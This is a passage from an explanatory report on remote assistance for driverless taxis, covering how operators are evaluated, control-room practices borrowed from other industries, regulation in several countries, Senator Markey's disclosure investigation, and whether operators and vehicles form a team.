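Waymo measures its operators by correctness and handling time. Motional similarly measures whether operators complete an exchange successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve the request. Speed is reasonable to measure because a stopped car can block a street, but it is much easier to measure than correctness. Software can time every answer, while someone may have to review the scene to judge whether an answer was right.

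Waymo's team leaders use a sample of each operator's work in monthly coaching sessions. If an operator gets one answer in 200 wrong and a supervisor checks 20 answers a month, the sample would contain no mistakes in about nine months out of ten (0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%). Any time the operator saved by looking less carefully, however, would show up immediately. Waymo does not say how many answers it checks or how it weighs accuracy against speed.

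A company could reduce this problem by checking more of the answers that matter most. For example, it could review every answer that lets a car pass a school bus, but only a few of the answers about whether a car is clean. It could also avoid setting the same time target for both kinds of answer.

After a mistake, Waymo withdraws an operator's certification, and Tesla takes operators with a gap in their knowledge off live work for coaching. At May Mobility, a manager discusses the case with the operator, and the company dismisses the operator if the problem is severe or continues. Removing someone from live work protects the public if that person is likely to repeat the error, but it could also discourage operators from admitting mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

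Rudin and colleagues recommend an approach called Just Culture, which other transport industries already use. Under it, employees can report safety concerns without punishment, and investigators look for faults in the tools and procedures as well as in what the person did. Aurora's letter describes a similar policy of not retaliating against people who report fatigue or safety problems. Waymo does not say whether operators who report their own mistakes also lose their certification.

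Rudin and colleagues also propose measures for the control room as a whole, including how long stopped vehicles wait for a response, how often crews have to retrieve them, and how often vehicles disrupt emergency services. These measures depend on staffing and software as well as individual effort, so a manager cannot improve all of them just by telling operators to work faster.

### Lessons from other control rooms

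For their review, Rudin and colleagues collected data at two control rooms for automated vehicles and drew on experts who had worked in others. They compared these control rooms with spaceflight, aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity. They did not test the resulting recommendations in a robotaxi service, so the comparisons are mainly a source of ideas to try.

Cybersecurity teams often sort incidents into tiers. The first tier receives every report, deals with minor problems and passes serious ones to more experienced colleagues. The most senior analysts write instructions for the others, who report back when the instructions don't work. Rudin and colleagues suggest a similar first tier for robotaxis, to handle reports from riders and the public as well as from vehicles. With a separate team of this kind, the surge of requests from cars during the San Francisco power cut might not have delayed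 calls from city officials.

Emergency services also put one person in charge of each incident. After a robotaxi crash, a rider may be speaking to one employee and the police to another while a third advises the car. If nobody has overall authority, the third employee could advise the car to move just as a police officer tells everyone to leave it where it is.

NASA's space shuttle controllers set aside an hour for each change of shift. The outgoing controller briefed the replacement at the workstation, and the replacement then explained the situation to colleagues, which gave them a chance to notice misunderstandings. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so each overlaps the next by an hour. Operators don't need to hand over a request that takes ten seconds, but they do need to hand over a longer incident, such as a crashed car still waiting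 for the police when the first shift ends at 2 p.m.

The controllers also used "voice loops", shared audio channels on which many people could listen but only some could speak. They could follow a problem elsewhere without interrupting the people solving it. Rudin and colleagues suggest a separate channel for each vehicle an operator supports. That would suit operators with a few assigned vehicles better than operators in a large pool, who may never deal with the same car twice in a shift.

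Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller, in *Breaking Ground*, describe a simple version of this kind of link. They observed the Swiss company LOXO testing an automated delivery vehicle in Bern in October 2024. One of the company's founders rode in the vehicle and phoned a software developer in Fribourg, who drove it remotely for part of the test. The two stayed on the phone for more than 40 minutes.

The founder said a remote driver can feel as if the vehicle is travelling 15 to 20 km/h faster than it is. The developer had plenty of experience with other vehicles but had driven this one on this road only once before, and he did not yet feel confident. He was running a technical test, so his experience may differ from that of an operator on an ordinary shift. He could also talk to a colleague in the vehicle, which an operator of a driverless service could not do.

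An operator in a large pool may not know the road where a car needs help. US airline dispatchers work on particular areas and routes, and Rudin and colleagues recommend that remote operators also learn the districts they serve. An operator who knows a street may recognise that a roadblock is there for a weekly market. But specialised operators are harder to move to another city's cars in an emergency, so Rudin and colleagues also suggest interactive maps and briefings from experienced local staff.

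### Talking to people in and around the vehicle

When a hailstorm hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei spent several hours checking that each one had stopped safely and phoning the passengers still inside. The software had handled the driving, but it could not check on the passengers or reassure them.

Passengers can also need help when nothing has gone wrong. One angry caller was a first-time rider frightened by an ordinary U-turn in fast traffic. Another passenger asked to go a little further than the chosen destination to get out of heavy rain. The in-car controls no longer allowed a change, so an operator sent the car guidance for the short detour.

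Such calls now take up more of the job at Pony.ai. Experienced operators told KrASIA that cars used to request help to get past parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks, but now usually manage without it. As these easy requests disappear, new operators get less practice in live traffic before they face harder requests, so simulations and long periods of supervision become more important.

Police officers and firefighters may have to deal with a driverless car before its passengers or operators explain what is happening. Rudin and colleagues recommend that companies meet local emergency services regularly and agree in advance who will contact whom. A telephone number or the QR code on a Waymo car helps only if someone answers quickly.

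Pedestrians and other drivers have even fewer ways to communicate with an operator. A human driver can nod to a road worker or wave someone across. Tener, Lanir and Boker, in *You, Me, and the AV*, propose giving operators similar signals through screens, speakers or lights on the vehicle. They describe three roles for the vehicle:

- As an "enabler", it carries a conversation much as a telephone does. A driver whose car is blocked might press a button on the vehicle and speak to the operator.
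- As an "augmenter", it adds to what the operator communicates. The operator might announce a plan to pass on the left, while the vehicle projects the planned path onto the road.
- As a "mediator", it delivers the message itself. The operator might type a warning about a breakdown for the vehicle to display, or speak a message for it to translate.

Tener and colleagues suggest that an operator could tell a police officer at a broken traffic light that a human controls the vehicle. That would be true and useful in remote driving, but in remote assistance it could mislead the officer, because the ADS decides when the vehicle moves. A pedestrian who hears "I can see you" may likewise assume the car will wait. A safer message would describe what the ADS is about to do, and the vehicle would have to withdraw that message at once if the plan changed.

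This is a research proposal, so there are no results yet on whether such signals make people safer. Tener and colleagues want to study how the signals affect operators' workload and pedestrians' trust. An operator who has to explain a delay to five bystanders will take longer to get the car moving, so pressure to keep handling times short would discourage conversations that might prevent an accident.

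### Skilled judgement or small tasks

Companies can reasonably argue that dividing the work this way uses human skill where it is most useful. Nobody has to sit through hours of ordinary driving, and operators who deal with unusual situations every day probably gain experience of them faster than taxi drivers. Some also build careers from the work. Of the five Pony.ai employees in KrASIA's account, three have become team leaders and one now trains new staff. Aurora says its operators can receive bonuses and company shares.

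This arrangement can also be described as driving work split into small tasks and given to people whom passengers never see. In Nissan's Seamless Autonomous Mobility, the early plan that resembled a call centre more than a control room, pauses for a remote worker's decision were an ordinary part of a journey. Many people who do small online tasks for AI companies prepare data or check results, but Nissan's mobility managers would have intervened directly in a vehicle's movements. A brief task of this kind can have immediate consequences on the road.

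Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, places Waymo's operators in a wider pattern of hidden and often low-paid work behind AI. His article does not include their wages, and its only pay figure, $15 an hour, is for people who helped train ChatGPT. Senator Markey similarly criticised the use of lower-paid labour abroad, according to The Straits Times, but the companies' letters do not include operators' pay. A correction to Sims's article withdrew its original claim that Waymo's cars switch control to remote drivers.

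Waymo's description supports both views, depending on the tier. Members of the Event Response Team manage an incident from the first call to the tow truck, which requires broad judgement and experience. Other operators may spend only a few seconds on each car. They may never find out whether their advice was good unless a supervisor tells them, whereas a driver sees the result of each decision. Operators in the Philippines cannot join the more senior Event Response Team without moving to the United States.

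Of these accounts, KrASIA's interviews describe the daily work most closely, but they come from one company and mostly from people who have done well there. Interviews with Waymo's operators in the Philippines would be better evidence of what work in the lower tiers is like. Yu Fei said of her first days without a supervisor, "You were truly responsible for the vehicle," although Pony.ai's operators cannot steer or brake a car.

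## Rules, responsibility and disclosure

An operator can feel responsible for a vehicle without legally being its driver. At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the company's operators, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." According to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), he added that Waymo is always in charge of the dynamic driving task. That term comes from J3016, an engineering standard that now affects what operators may legally do.

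### Why the label matters

Suppose an operator in Manila helps a driverless car past traffic cones in San Francisco. If she approves a path and the automated driving system follows it, California treats her as a remote assistant. If she steers the car herself, she is a remote driver and needs a state permit. From July 2028, she will also have to be in the United States to steer the car remotely.

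Lawmakers have good reason to be stricter about remote driving than remote assistance, because a remote driver must react to traffic in real time over a network. But a remote assistant's mistake can be just as serious. A rule that covered only remote drivers would not have applied to the operator who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin, because that operator never touched the car's controls.

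The distinction also gives companies a reason to design and describe their tools as assistance. For example, the Waymo staff allowed to use the 2 mph shoulder tool might need permits if California classed it as driving. They all work in the United States, so a rule on location would not affect them.

### Germany, the United Kingdom and China

Germany has allowed remote assistance since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act gives the work to a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. Supervisors need a technical qualification as well as a driving licence. The vehicle must be able to propose manoeuvres, and it must not carry out one from the supervisor that would endanger people. German law requires this last safeguard, which most of the American companies only describe in letters.

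In November 2023, Baumann and colleagues wrote that Germany had no rules for remote driving and allowed it only in individually authorised tests. A separate ordinance, the StVFernLV, has permitted remote driving since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. Under this ordinance, the person at the remote controls counts as the vehicle's driver, unlike the technical supervisor.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if no individual controls it and no individual monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A shuttle would therefore not qualify while someone watched it with a hand on the emergency stop. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how an autonomous vehicle drives. Journeys without anyone on board who could take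 over also need a licensed operator, which in the Act means an organisation, not a control-room worker. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible. It also advised against prosecuting remote drivers for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and said the company should be held responsible instead. This is fair to the driver, who cannot inspect the network or the vehicle's brakes before setting off.

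Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 let fully autonomous taxis run in designated areas with remote safety operators, if the city government consents and there is at least one operator for every three vehicles. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't let a company use fewer operators per vehicle if its software needs less help.

### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. They set qualifications and training for remote drivers and remote assistants. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the original proposal would have required a dedicated permit for each role, but the final version requires one only for remote drivers. Remote assistants need a valid driver's licence. Sidley's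 summary does not specify whether a foreign licence qualifies, which matters for Waymo's operators in the Philippines, who hold local licences. The DMV's adopted text applies the same staffing requirements to commercial services as to tests. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged.

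Other duties apply to the control room as a whole. Since 1 July 2026, a company with driverless vehicles has had to keep an emergency telephone line that a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds. Before that rule, a city caller spent 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco power cut. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice link, and the company must direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes of an official request. The operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs.

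Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Companies will have to send local technicians immediately when a vehicle is stuck or blocks traffic. If a vehicle obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency, a city or county can seek a penalty of up to $10,000.

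The bill was much stricter in March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a version that applied the location and licence rules to remote assistants too, and required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco in December 2025, so it would have needed more than 330 people on duty for those cars. Two months later, it reported about 70 for its entire fleet. Waymo would also have had to stop using its Philippine centres for cars in California.

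In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on two very different jobs. This argument against the licence and ratio rules is strong for workers who check whether a car is clean, but weaker for those who decide whether it may pass a school bus. A law could instead set requirements by the type of question a worker answers, much as Waymo already does with its certifications.

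Instead of the ratio, the signed law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Read literally, this requirement concerns connections more than staffing, and a company could have plenty of bandwidth but too few operators to use it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the February hearing, "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers" (CBS News, *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*). Under his approach, the company is responsible for a mistake whether the software or an operator caused it.

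California takes a similar approach to traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. If the Austin incident had happened in California, the notice would have gone to Waymo, not to the operator in Michigan.

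The notice must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. This requirement works for remote assistance, in which the automated driving system is always driving, but it could fail to cover cases where a remote driver has taken over. An officer at the roadside may be unable to tell which was happening, so the answer would have to come from the company's logs.

Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, is liable for injuries regardless of fault. An injured cyclist therefore does not have to prove whether the technical supervisor or the software made the mistake. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

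In the United States, the facts of a crash may never become public. According to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*, Smith told the senators that companies often settle crash claims through arbitration, which is slanted in their favour and sometimes secret. An arbitrator might learn that an operator gave bad advice without other passengers or the regulator hearing of it.

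Regulators also depend on companies for evidence. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

### Senator Markey's investigation

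On 3 February 2026, the day before the hearing, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. He asked how often operators intervene, where they work, what qualifications they need, how long signals take and how the companies protect their systems from attack. His staff followed up with further questions and published the results on 31 March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported five main findings:

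1. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators help vehicles.
2. Only Waymo uses operators overseas.
3. Only Waymo has a substantial share of operators without a US driver's licence.
4. Latency varies widely, and each company appears to set its own limit.
5. Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

The companies' refusals to answer are the best-supported finding, because the other findings depend on what the companies chose to write and whether it was accurate. Markey's staff did not inspect control rooms or logs, so the investigation is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safely they work.

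The fifth finding is slightly too broad, because Tesla does not claim in its letter that its cars have a general ability to reject an operator's advice. That makes it more troubling that Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators intervene. The senator's office also argues that this is more troubling, but because Tesla's operators may drive the cars.

Markey argues that passing an American driving test shows that someone knows American roads. Motional makes an exception for a few operators who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. This is sensible, since operators can judge a camera image without being able to press a pedal. It also suggests that a licence is only a rough guide to whether someone can do the job. A test on school buses, lane markings and hand signals in the cities an operator serves would be more relevant, wherever the operator lives. Waymo says it screens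 its operators for drug use and criminal records, but outsiders cannot compare the error rates of its Philippine and American staff.

Markey also objects to overseas work because of cybersecurity and the risk that hostile actors could take over a control room. A better test of operators' driving judgment would not address these concerns. Foreign law may also limit what American investigators can obtain from a control room abroad.

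### Why the companies keep intervention rates secret

Waymo told Markey that its request rate is a trade secret. A rival who knew the rate and how long operators take to answer could estimate Waymo's labour cost per mile, and an investor could judge how close the company was to making a profit. But a regulator could keep the figure confidential, so its commercial value is a poor reason to withhold it from one. Cruise and Motional have also published related figures without obvious harm. Cruise disclosed how much of the time its cars were receiving assistance, and Motional disclosed what share of its interactions involved static obstacles.

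Companies can also object that their figures are not comparable. Suppose one company's cars send ten requests per 1,000 miles, but nine are precautionary and the ADS resolves the situation before anyone replies. Another company's cars send two over the same distance, and both need an answer. The first company appears five times as dependent on people based on its request rate, although its operators supply half as many answers.

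Markey's office replies that the public needs these figures to judge claims of autonomy, because frequent help would show a heavy reliance on people even if nobody steers the cars remotely. The companies' objection is a good reason not to publish a single unexplained number, but it does not justify publishing nothing. A regulator could define what counts as a request, a completed answer and an unnecessary precaution, and require every company to use those definitions.

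### What the federal government has done since

Along with the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released a letter urging NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. Markey also promised a bill on operators' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. His earlier proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, January 2026). These reports would cover many of the cases in which cars get stuck, but not the instructions operators send to the cars.

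NHTSA has acted mainly on emergency response. On 8 July, it wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that three weeks later the agency opened a public docket for new guidance, with remote assistance as one of its topics. The new guidance will replace guidance from 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and accept comments for a year. The finished chapter on remote assistance would still be guidance, so companies could decline to follow it.

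The agency has also dropped one possible source of information. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that on 25 June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have put participating companies' driverless operations under closer federal review. A separate plan for permanent incident-reporting rules is still under way.

Existing federal reporting focuses on crashes. Under an order first issued in 2021, companies must tell NHTSA about certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency narrowed the order in June 2025 to remove crashes that seldom led to follow-up. If a car illegally passes a school bus on an operator's advice but hits no one, the company files no crash report.

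NHTSA could in principle obtain more data on remote assistance by requiring it as a condition of exemptions. A company needs an exemption to sell or commercially run vehicles that do not meet federal design standards, such as robotaxis without a steering wheel. The agency can now attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them over time. It has allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under an exemption. A data requirement would not apply to companies whose vehicles already meet the standards.

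Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on 3 August that would require an emergency hotline and minimum standards for working with first responders. The Legal 500 considers it unlikely to progress in the current Congress. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, would have overridden state and local laws on autonomous vehicles in the version that California's Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in April. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also asked Congress for a voluntary national pilot programme with authority to override state law. If either proposal passed without federal rules for operators, California's requirements could disappear.

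### Which figures would help

California has replaced "disengagements", a misleading measure, with a better one, "immobilizations". A disengagement occurs when a test driver or the system turns off autonomous mode. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried first and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

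This definition excludes most of the delays that remote assistance resolves. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported from the San Francisco power cut, more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Fewer than 64 would therefore count as immobilisations, even if some of the other stops had blocked a junction for many minutes while the car waited for an answer.

Several other figures would help to fill the gap, though a company could meet any of them in an unhelpful way.

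| Figure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, by type | Which situations the ADS cannot resolve alone | It falls if cars become less cautious or drive easier miles |
| Share of answers acted on | How often the ADS rejects advice | A high share may mean good advice or weak checks |
| Waiting time | Whether there are enough operators | It depends on when the clock starts |
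| Wrong answers, by type | How reliable operators are | A company that checks more answers finds more errors |
| Remote driving sessions, with distance and speed | How often a person replaces the ADS | A company may class short movements as commands |

A change in where cars drive can distort the request rate even if the software stays the same. If cars send ten requests per 1,000 miles in a city and none on freeways, the overall rate drops to five once half their miles are on freeways. Reporting a separate rate for each type of road would prevent this. A falling rate is an improvement only if mistakes do not rise with it, because a company can reduce requests by letting the ADS proceed when it is less certain.

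The share of answers the ADS acted on needs similar care. The wrong "No" in Austin would raise that share because the ADS accepted it. Companies should also report how many answers arrived after the car had already moved on, because these could otherwise look like bad advice that the ADS rejected.

Companies should measure waiting times from when the vehicle sends its request, not from when an operator opens the software, which is when Aurora's session recordings start. A quarterly average would also hide an emergency. If a power cut produced 0.5% of a company's requests in a quarter and each waited 20 minutes, the median and the 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of requests receive an answer) would barely change. To reveal such an emergency, the company would also have to publish waiting times for its worst hour.

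Error rates are the most valuable of these figures and the easiest to dilute with routine tasks. If operators check a million cabins without a mistake and answer 1,000 questions about school buses, 20 of them wrongly, their overall error rate is 0.002%, but their error rate for school buses is 2%. The school bus rate is the one that matters, and it is credible only if someone reviews those answers whether or not an incident followed.

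### What an audit can add

A company that wants to keep its figures private could let outsiders examine them. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit found that the company's remote assistance follows the AVSC's best practice. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's description of its own work, because an auditor can examine procedures and training that the public cannot see.

But a company can follow the best practice and still have long queues or a badly worded question. Waymo's account of the audit does not include an error rate, waiting times or the share of advice that was rejected. The audit took place before the wrong answer in Austin in January 2026, and Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD has since reviewed how Waymo's operators handle school buses.

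A more useful audit would give the auditor a random sample of requests, with the images the operator saw and a record of what the car did next. The auditor could decide the correct answer to each request before seeing the operator's answer, then publish the error rate for each type of question. The public would learn how often Waymo's operators are wrong about school buses, for example, even if Waymo kept its total number of requests secret.

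## Whether operator and vehicle work as a team

Waymo says its operators give "advice", and Aurora used the same word in its letter to Senator Markey. Some researchers describe operators and vehicles as a team. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) analyse remote operators and the ADS together, drawing on control rooms in the nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime industries. The description matters because a good adviser and a good teammate need different things from the vehicle.

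### What researchers mean by a team

A central 2022 review by O'Neill, McNeese, Barron and Schelble sets out criteria for human-autonomy teams, which McNeese summarises in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. A team must have at least two members who work interdependently toward a common goal. At least one member must be an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency. An ADS that can refuse an operator's path probably meets this last condition, but a remote-controlled toy car does not.

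*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that most of the 76 empirical studies it reviewed took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work.

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is stricter, reserving "teaming" for the closest form of collaboration, in which the members also bond socially. By that definition, an operator and a vehicle cannot be a team, because an ADS cannot feel loyalty.

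Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began with what people need to coordinate over time. They need an agreement to work together, often unspoken, the ability to predict and direct one another, and common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. The agreement also obliges anyone about to drop out to signal it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital might switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

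Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into requirements for engineers. Each partner should be able to observe the other's relevant status and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to rely on it, and influence what it does through commands, suggestions or warnings.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of interdependence. A "hard" dependency exists when one partner cannot do the job alone, as when an ADS cannot work out where a line of traffic cones leads. A "soft" dependency exists when a partner could manage alone but would do better with help, as when an operator tells a car about a street market before it gets there. In the researchers' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

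A remedy for one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets help with navigation from a guide dog but now has to control where the dog goes. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals had a similar effect. They began as soft support, an extra precaution, but the cars then waited for the replies and could not proceed without them.

### Three arrangements compared

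The table applies these requirements to an operator from a shared pool who answers one question and leaves, an operator who watches the same vehicles for a whole shift, and a remote driver.

| Requirement | Pooled operator | Operator with the same vehicles | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependent work | Yes, for one decision | Yes, over many events | Little in direct control, more in shared control |
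| Common goal | Continuing one trip safely | Keeping the whole group moving safely | Getting one vehicle past a problem |
| Observing each other | The operator sees the scene, but the ADS receives only an answer | The operator also sees how the scene developed | The driver sees video, and shared-control software reads the driver's inputs |
| Predicting each other | From training and the display | Also from experience with these vehicles | Good until the software overrides an input |
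| Directing each other | The operator advises and the ADS may refuse | The same, but the operator may also step in unasked | The driver steers, and shared-control software may overrule |
| Continuing coordination | No | Yes, if the operator does more than watch | Yes, until the drive ends |
| **Result** | Not a team | Closest to a team | A limited team, and only in shared control |

A pooled operator and a vehicle usually lack the continuing coordination of a team, because the operator leaves before either has to adjust to what the other does next. The operator might pass O'Neill's test for the few seconds an exchange lasts. But a pedestrian who gives a lost motorist directions also helps with the trip, and nobody would call those two a team.

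The operator and the ADS may also not fully share a goal. The ADS does what its engineers designed it to do, while the operator works toward what the company asks for. Klein and colleagues write that partners must sometimes set aside their own short-term goals for the joint one. This is hard for an operator whose manager measures handling time.

An operator with the same vehicles all day can also give soft support, such as spotting road works from growing delays, as in the Scania study. This depends on having followed the vehicles for some time. An operator who only watches for a red border on a screen is not coordinating with the vehicles, even if they are the same ones all day.

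In direct control, the vehicle is closer to a tool than a teammate, because the ADS contributes little or nothing. Shared control is different because the driver and the software both control the same movement at the same time. If the connection fails, however, the driver stops contributing without giving the warning that Klein and colleagues require.

Existing research on human-agent teams applies least well to pooled operators. Chung, Holder and colleagues classified the 25 test environments used in 68 studies of these teams. A large share of the studies paired one person with one agent, usually with the person in charge, and the way the two worked together rarely changed over time. A pooled operator, who works with a different vehicle on every request, has little in common with the participants in those studies.

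An operator and vehicle that meet the criteria may still work together badly. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws partly on studies of remotely piloted aircraft, reports that teams with software agents had significantly poorer coordinated awareness than all-human teams. One explanation is that the agents failed to anticipate what others needed, especially during unexpected events. An ADS is most likely to need an operator when something unexpected happens, so assigning vehicles to operators for a shift would not by itself solve this problem.

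### Shared knowledge in an exchange of seconds

An operator and a vehicle that exchange one question cannot develop the understanding that two people gain from years of working together, but they may not need it. Johnson and colleagues argue that the partners' dependence on each other determines what common ground they need. A question about a school bus requires quite little. The operator and the engineers who wrote the software must mean the same thing by "active signals", and the operator must know what the car will do after a "No".

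A company can establish this shared knowledge in advance. Klein and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover replace shared experience with explicit procedures. Waymo's certification for each type of request could serve the same purpose, as could a display that uses the same symbols for every vehicle. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, an editorial on several new studies, notes that the instructions and examples a team receives can strongly influence its common ground.

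Knowledge from training has an advantage over personal experience because a company can correct it for all operators at once, but it can also become outdated for all of them at once. When Waymo's August 2025 software release changed how cars behaved beside school buses, operators who had learned the earlier behaviour would have expected the wrong thing unless someone told them about the change. Correa-Jullian and colleagues likewise warn that software updates may change operators' tasks and the procedures they need.

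Klein and colleagues doubt that procedures and shared displays are enough. In an army exercise they watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because he could not tell from the display whether that person had noticed. An ADS has the same difficulty when an operator who may have looked at the wrong vehicle answers "No". The commander could check by phone, but a pooled operator may have left by the time the ADS detects a conflict.

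More time working with a vehicle does not guarantee that an operator will understand it better. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers drive a small robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. The robot sent them questions, and the researchers triggered some of these with false sensor readings. When it reported a high temperature and requested a new safety limit, two participants set the limit as high as they could to avoid another interruption. A third raised it only slightly and expected to hear from the robot again.

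Other misunderstandings came from missing information. The robot sent the question "Can I drive through?" with a picture from its front camera, which the researchers had expected to make the meaning obvious. One participant still wanted to know what the robot was about to drive through. Another assumed that each new command would cancel the questions already waiting, and could not understand why the robot would not move. Fong and colleagues concluded that users need some training in why questions arise and what happens if nobody answers.

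The volunteers had to drive and answer questions at the same time, which is harder than a remote assistant's job. The study was also too small to show how common each mistake would be. But the mistakes were about how the robot worked, and a short explanation at the start might have prevented several of them. For a pooled operator, a clear question and good training would probably help more than another half hour with the same car.

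### The dispute over the word

Critics, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object that calling software a teammate obscures human responsibility and suggests abilities the software lacks. If a "team" passes a school bus, the blame seems to fall partly on an ADS, which cannot pay a fine or appear in court. The people who could have prevented the mistake include those who worded the question, trained the operator or decided that a single "No" was enough to move the car.

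The word "team" may also lead operators to expect too much of the car. In Austin, the car stopped for a bus, then drove on when the operator answered "No". A human colleague would probably have objected. An operator who thinks of the car as a colleague might count on such an objection and answer less carefully.

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with one another. They thought software might at best one day be a teammate in the way a young child or a novice can be. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also accept limits to comparing an automated driving system with a human teammate. They treat failing sensors or a lack of computing power as the system's equivalent of an operator's tiredness, but consider team cohesion and awareness of roles more applicable to the people.

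Avoiding the word would not stop people from misjudging the software. Fong's volunteers had heard only that the robot might ask questions from time to time. One still assumed that a question probably meant something urgent. Another said the robot would repeat a question until the user gave in, but it repeated some questions because its battery voltage kept fluctuating. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than an equal.

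Defenders of the concept reply that it directs designers' attention to coordination. The usual alternative is to list the tasks in a job and assign each one to a person or a machine. Johnson and colleagues cite an old criticism that this method, taken literally, leaves out the problem of coordination. In Austin, stopping was the ADS's task, identifying the bus was the operator's, and driving on was the ADS's. Such a list assigns every task but doesn't specify what should happen when the operator's answer contradicts the reason for stopping.

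Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, warn that if engineers automate whatever they can and give operators the "left-over" tasks, operators may have to compensate for software that is not good enough for the roads it drives on. This can also make the job less satisfying.

The reply gives good reasons to study coordination, but it does not show that designers need to call the vehicle a teammate. Andersson and Söderman make much the same argument by treating the control room as a system of people, technology and organisation, and by "teamwork" they mostly mean collaboration among the staff. The word "team" fits an operator, a senior colleague and a field crew dealing with the aftermath of a crash, because they share a goal and can question one another until they agree.

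"Advice" fairly describes who has the final say, since at most of these companies the ADS may reject the operator's suggestions. But people can usually judge whether the advice they get is sensible, whereas an ADS that requests a fact it cannot establish has little basis for checking the answer. The word also makes the operator's part sound optional, even when the car will not move without it.

The word also covers different relationships. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which each participant monitored four software agents, "advice" meant that an agent suggested what an object was and the person decided. In remote assistance, the person advises and the software decides. In another of the experiment's conditions, called "consent", the software acted if the person approved. "Consent" is a better name for what happens when a Motional operator approves the car's plan.

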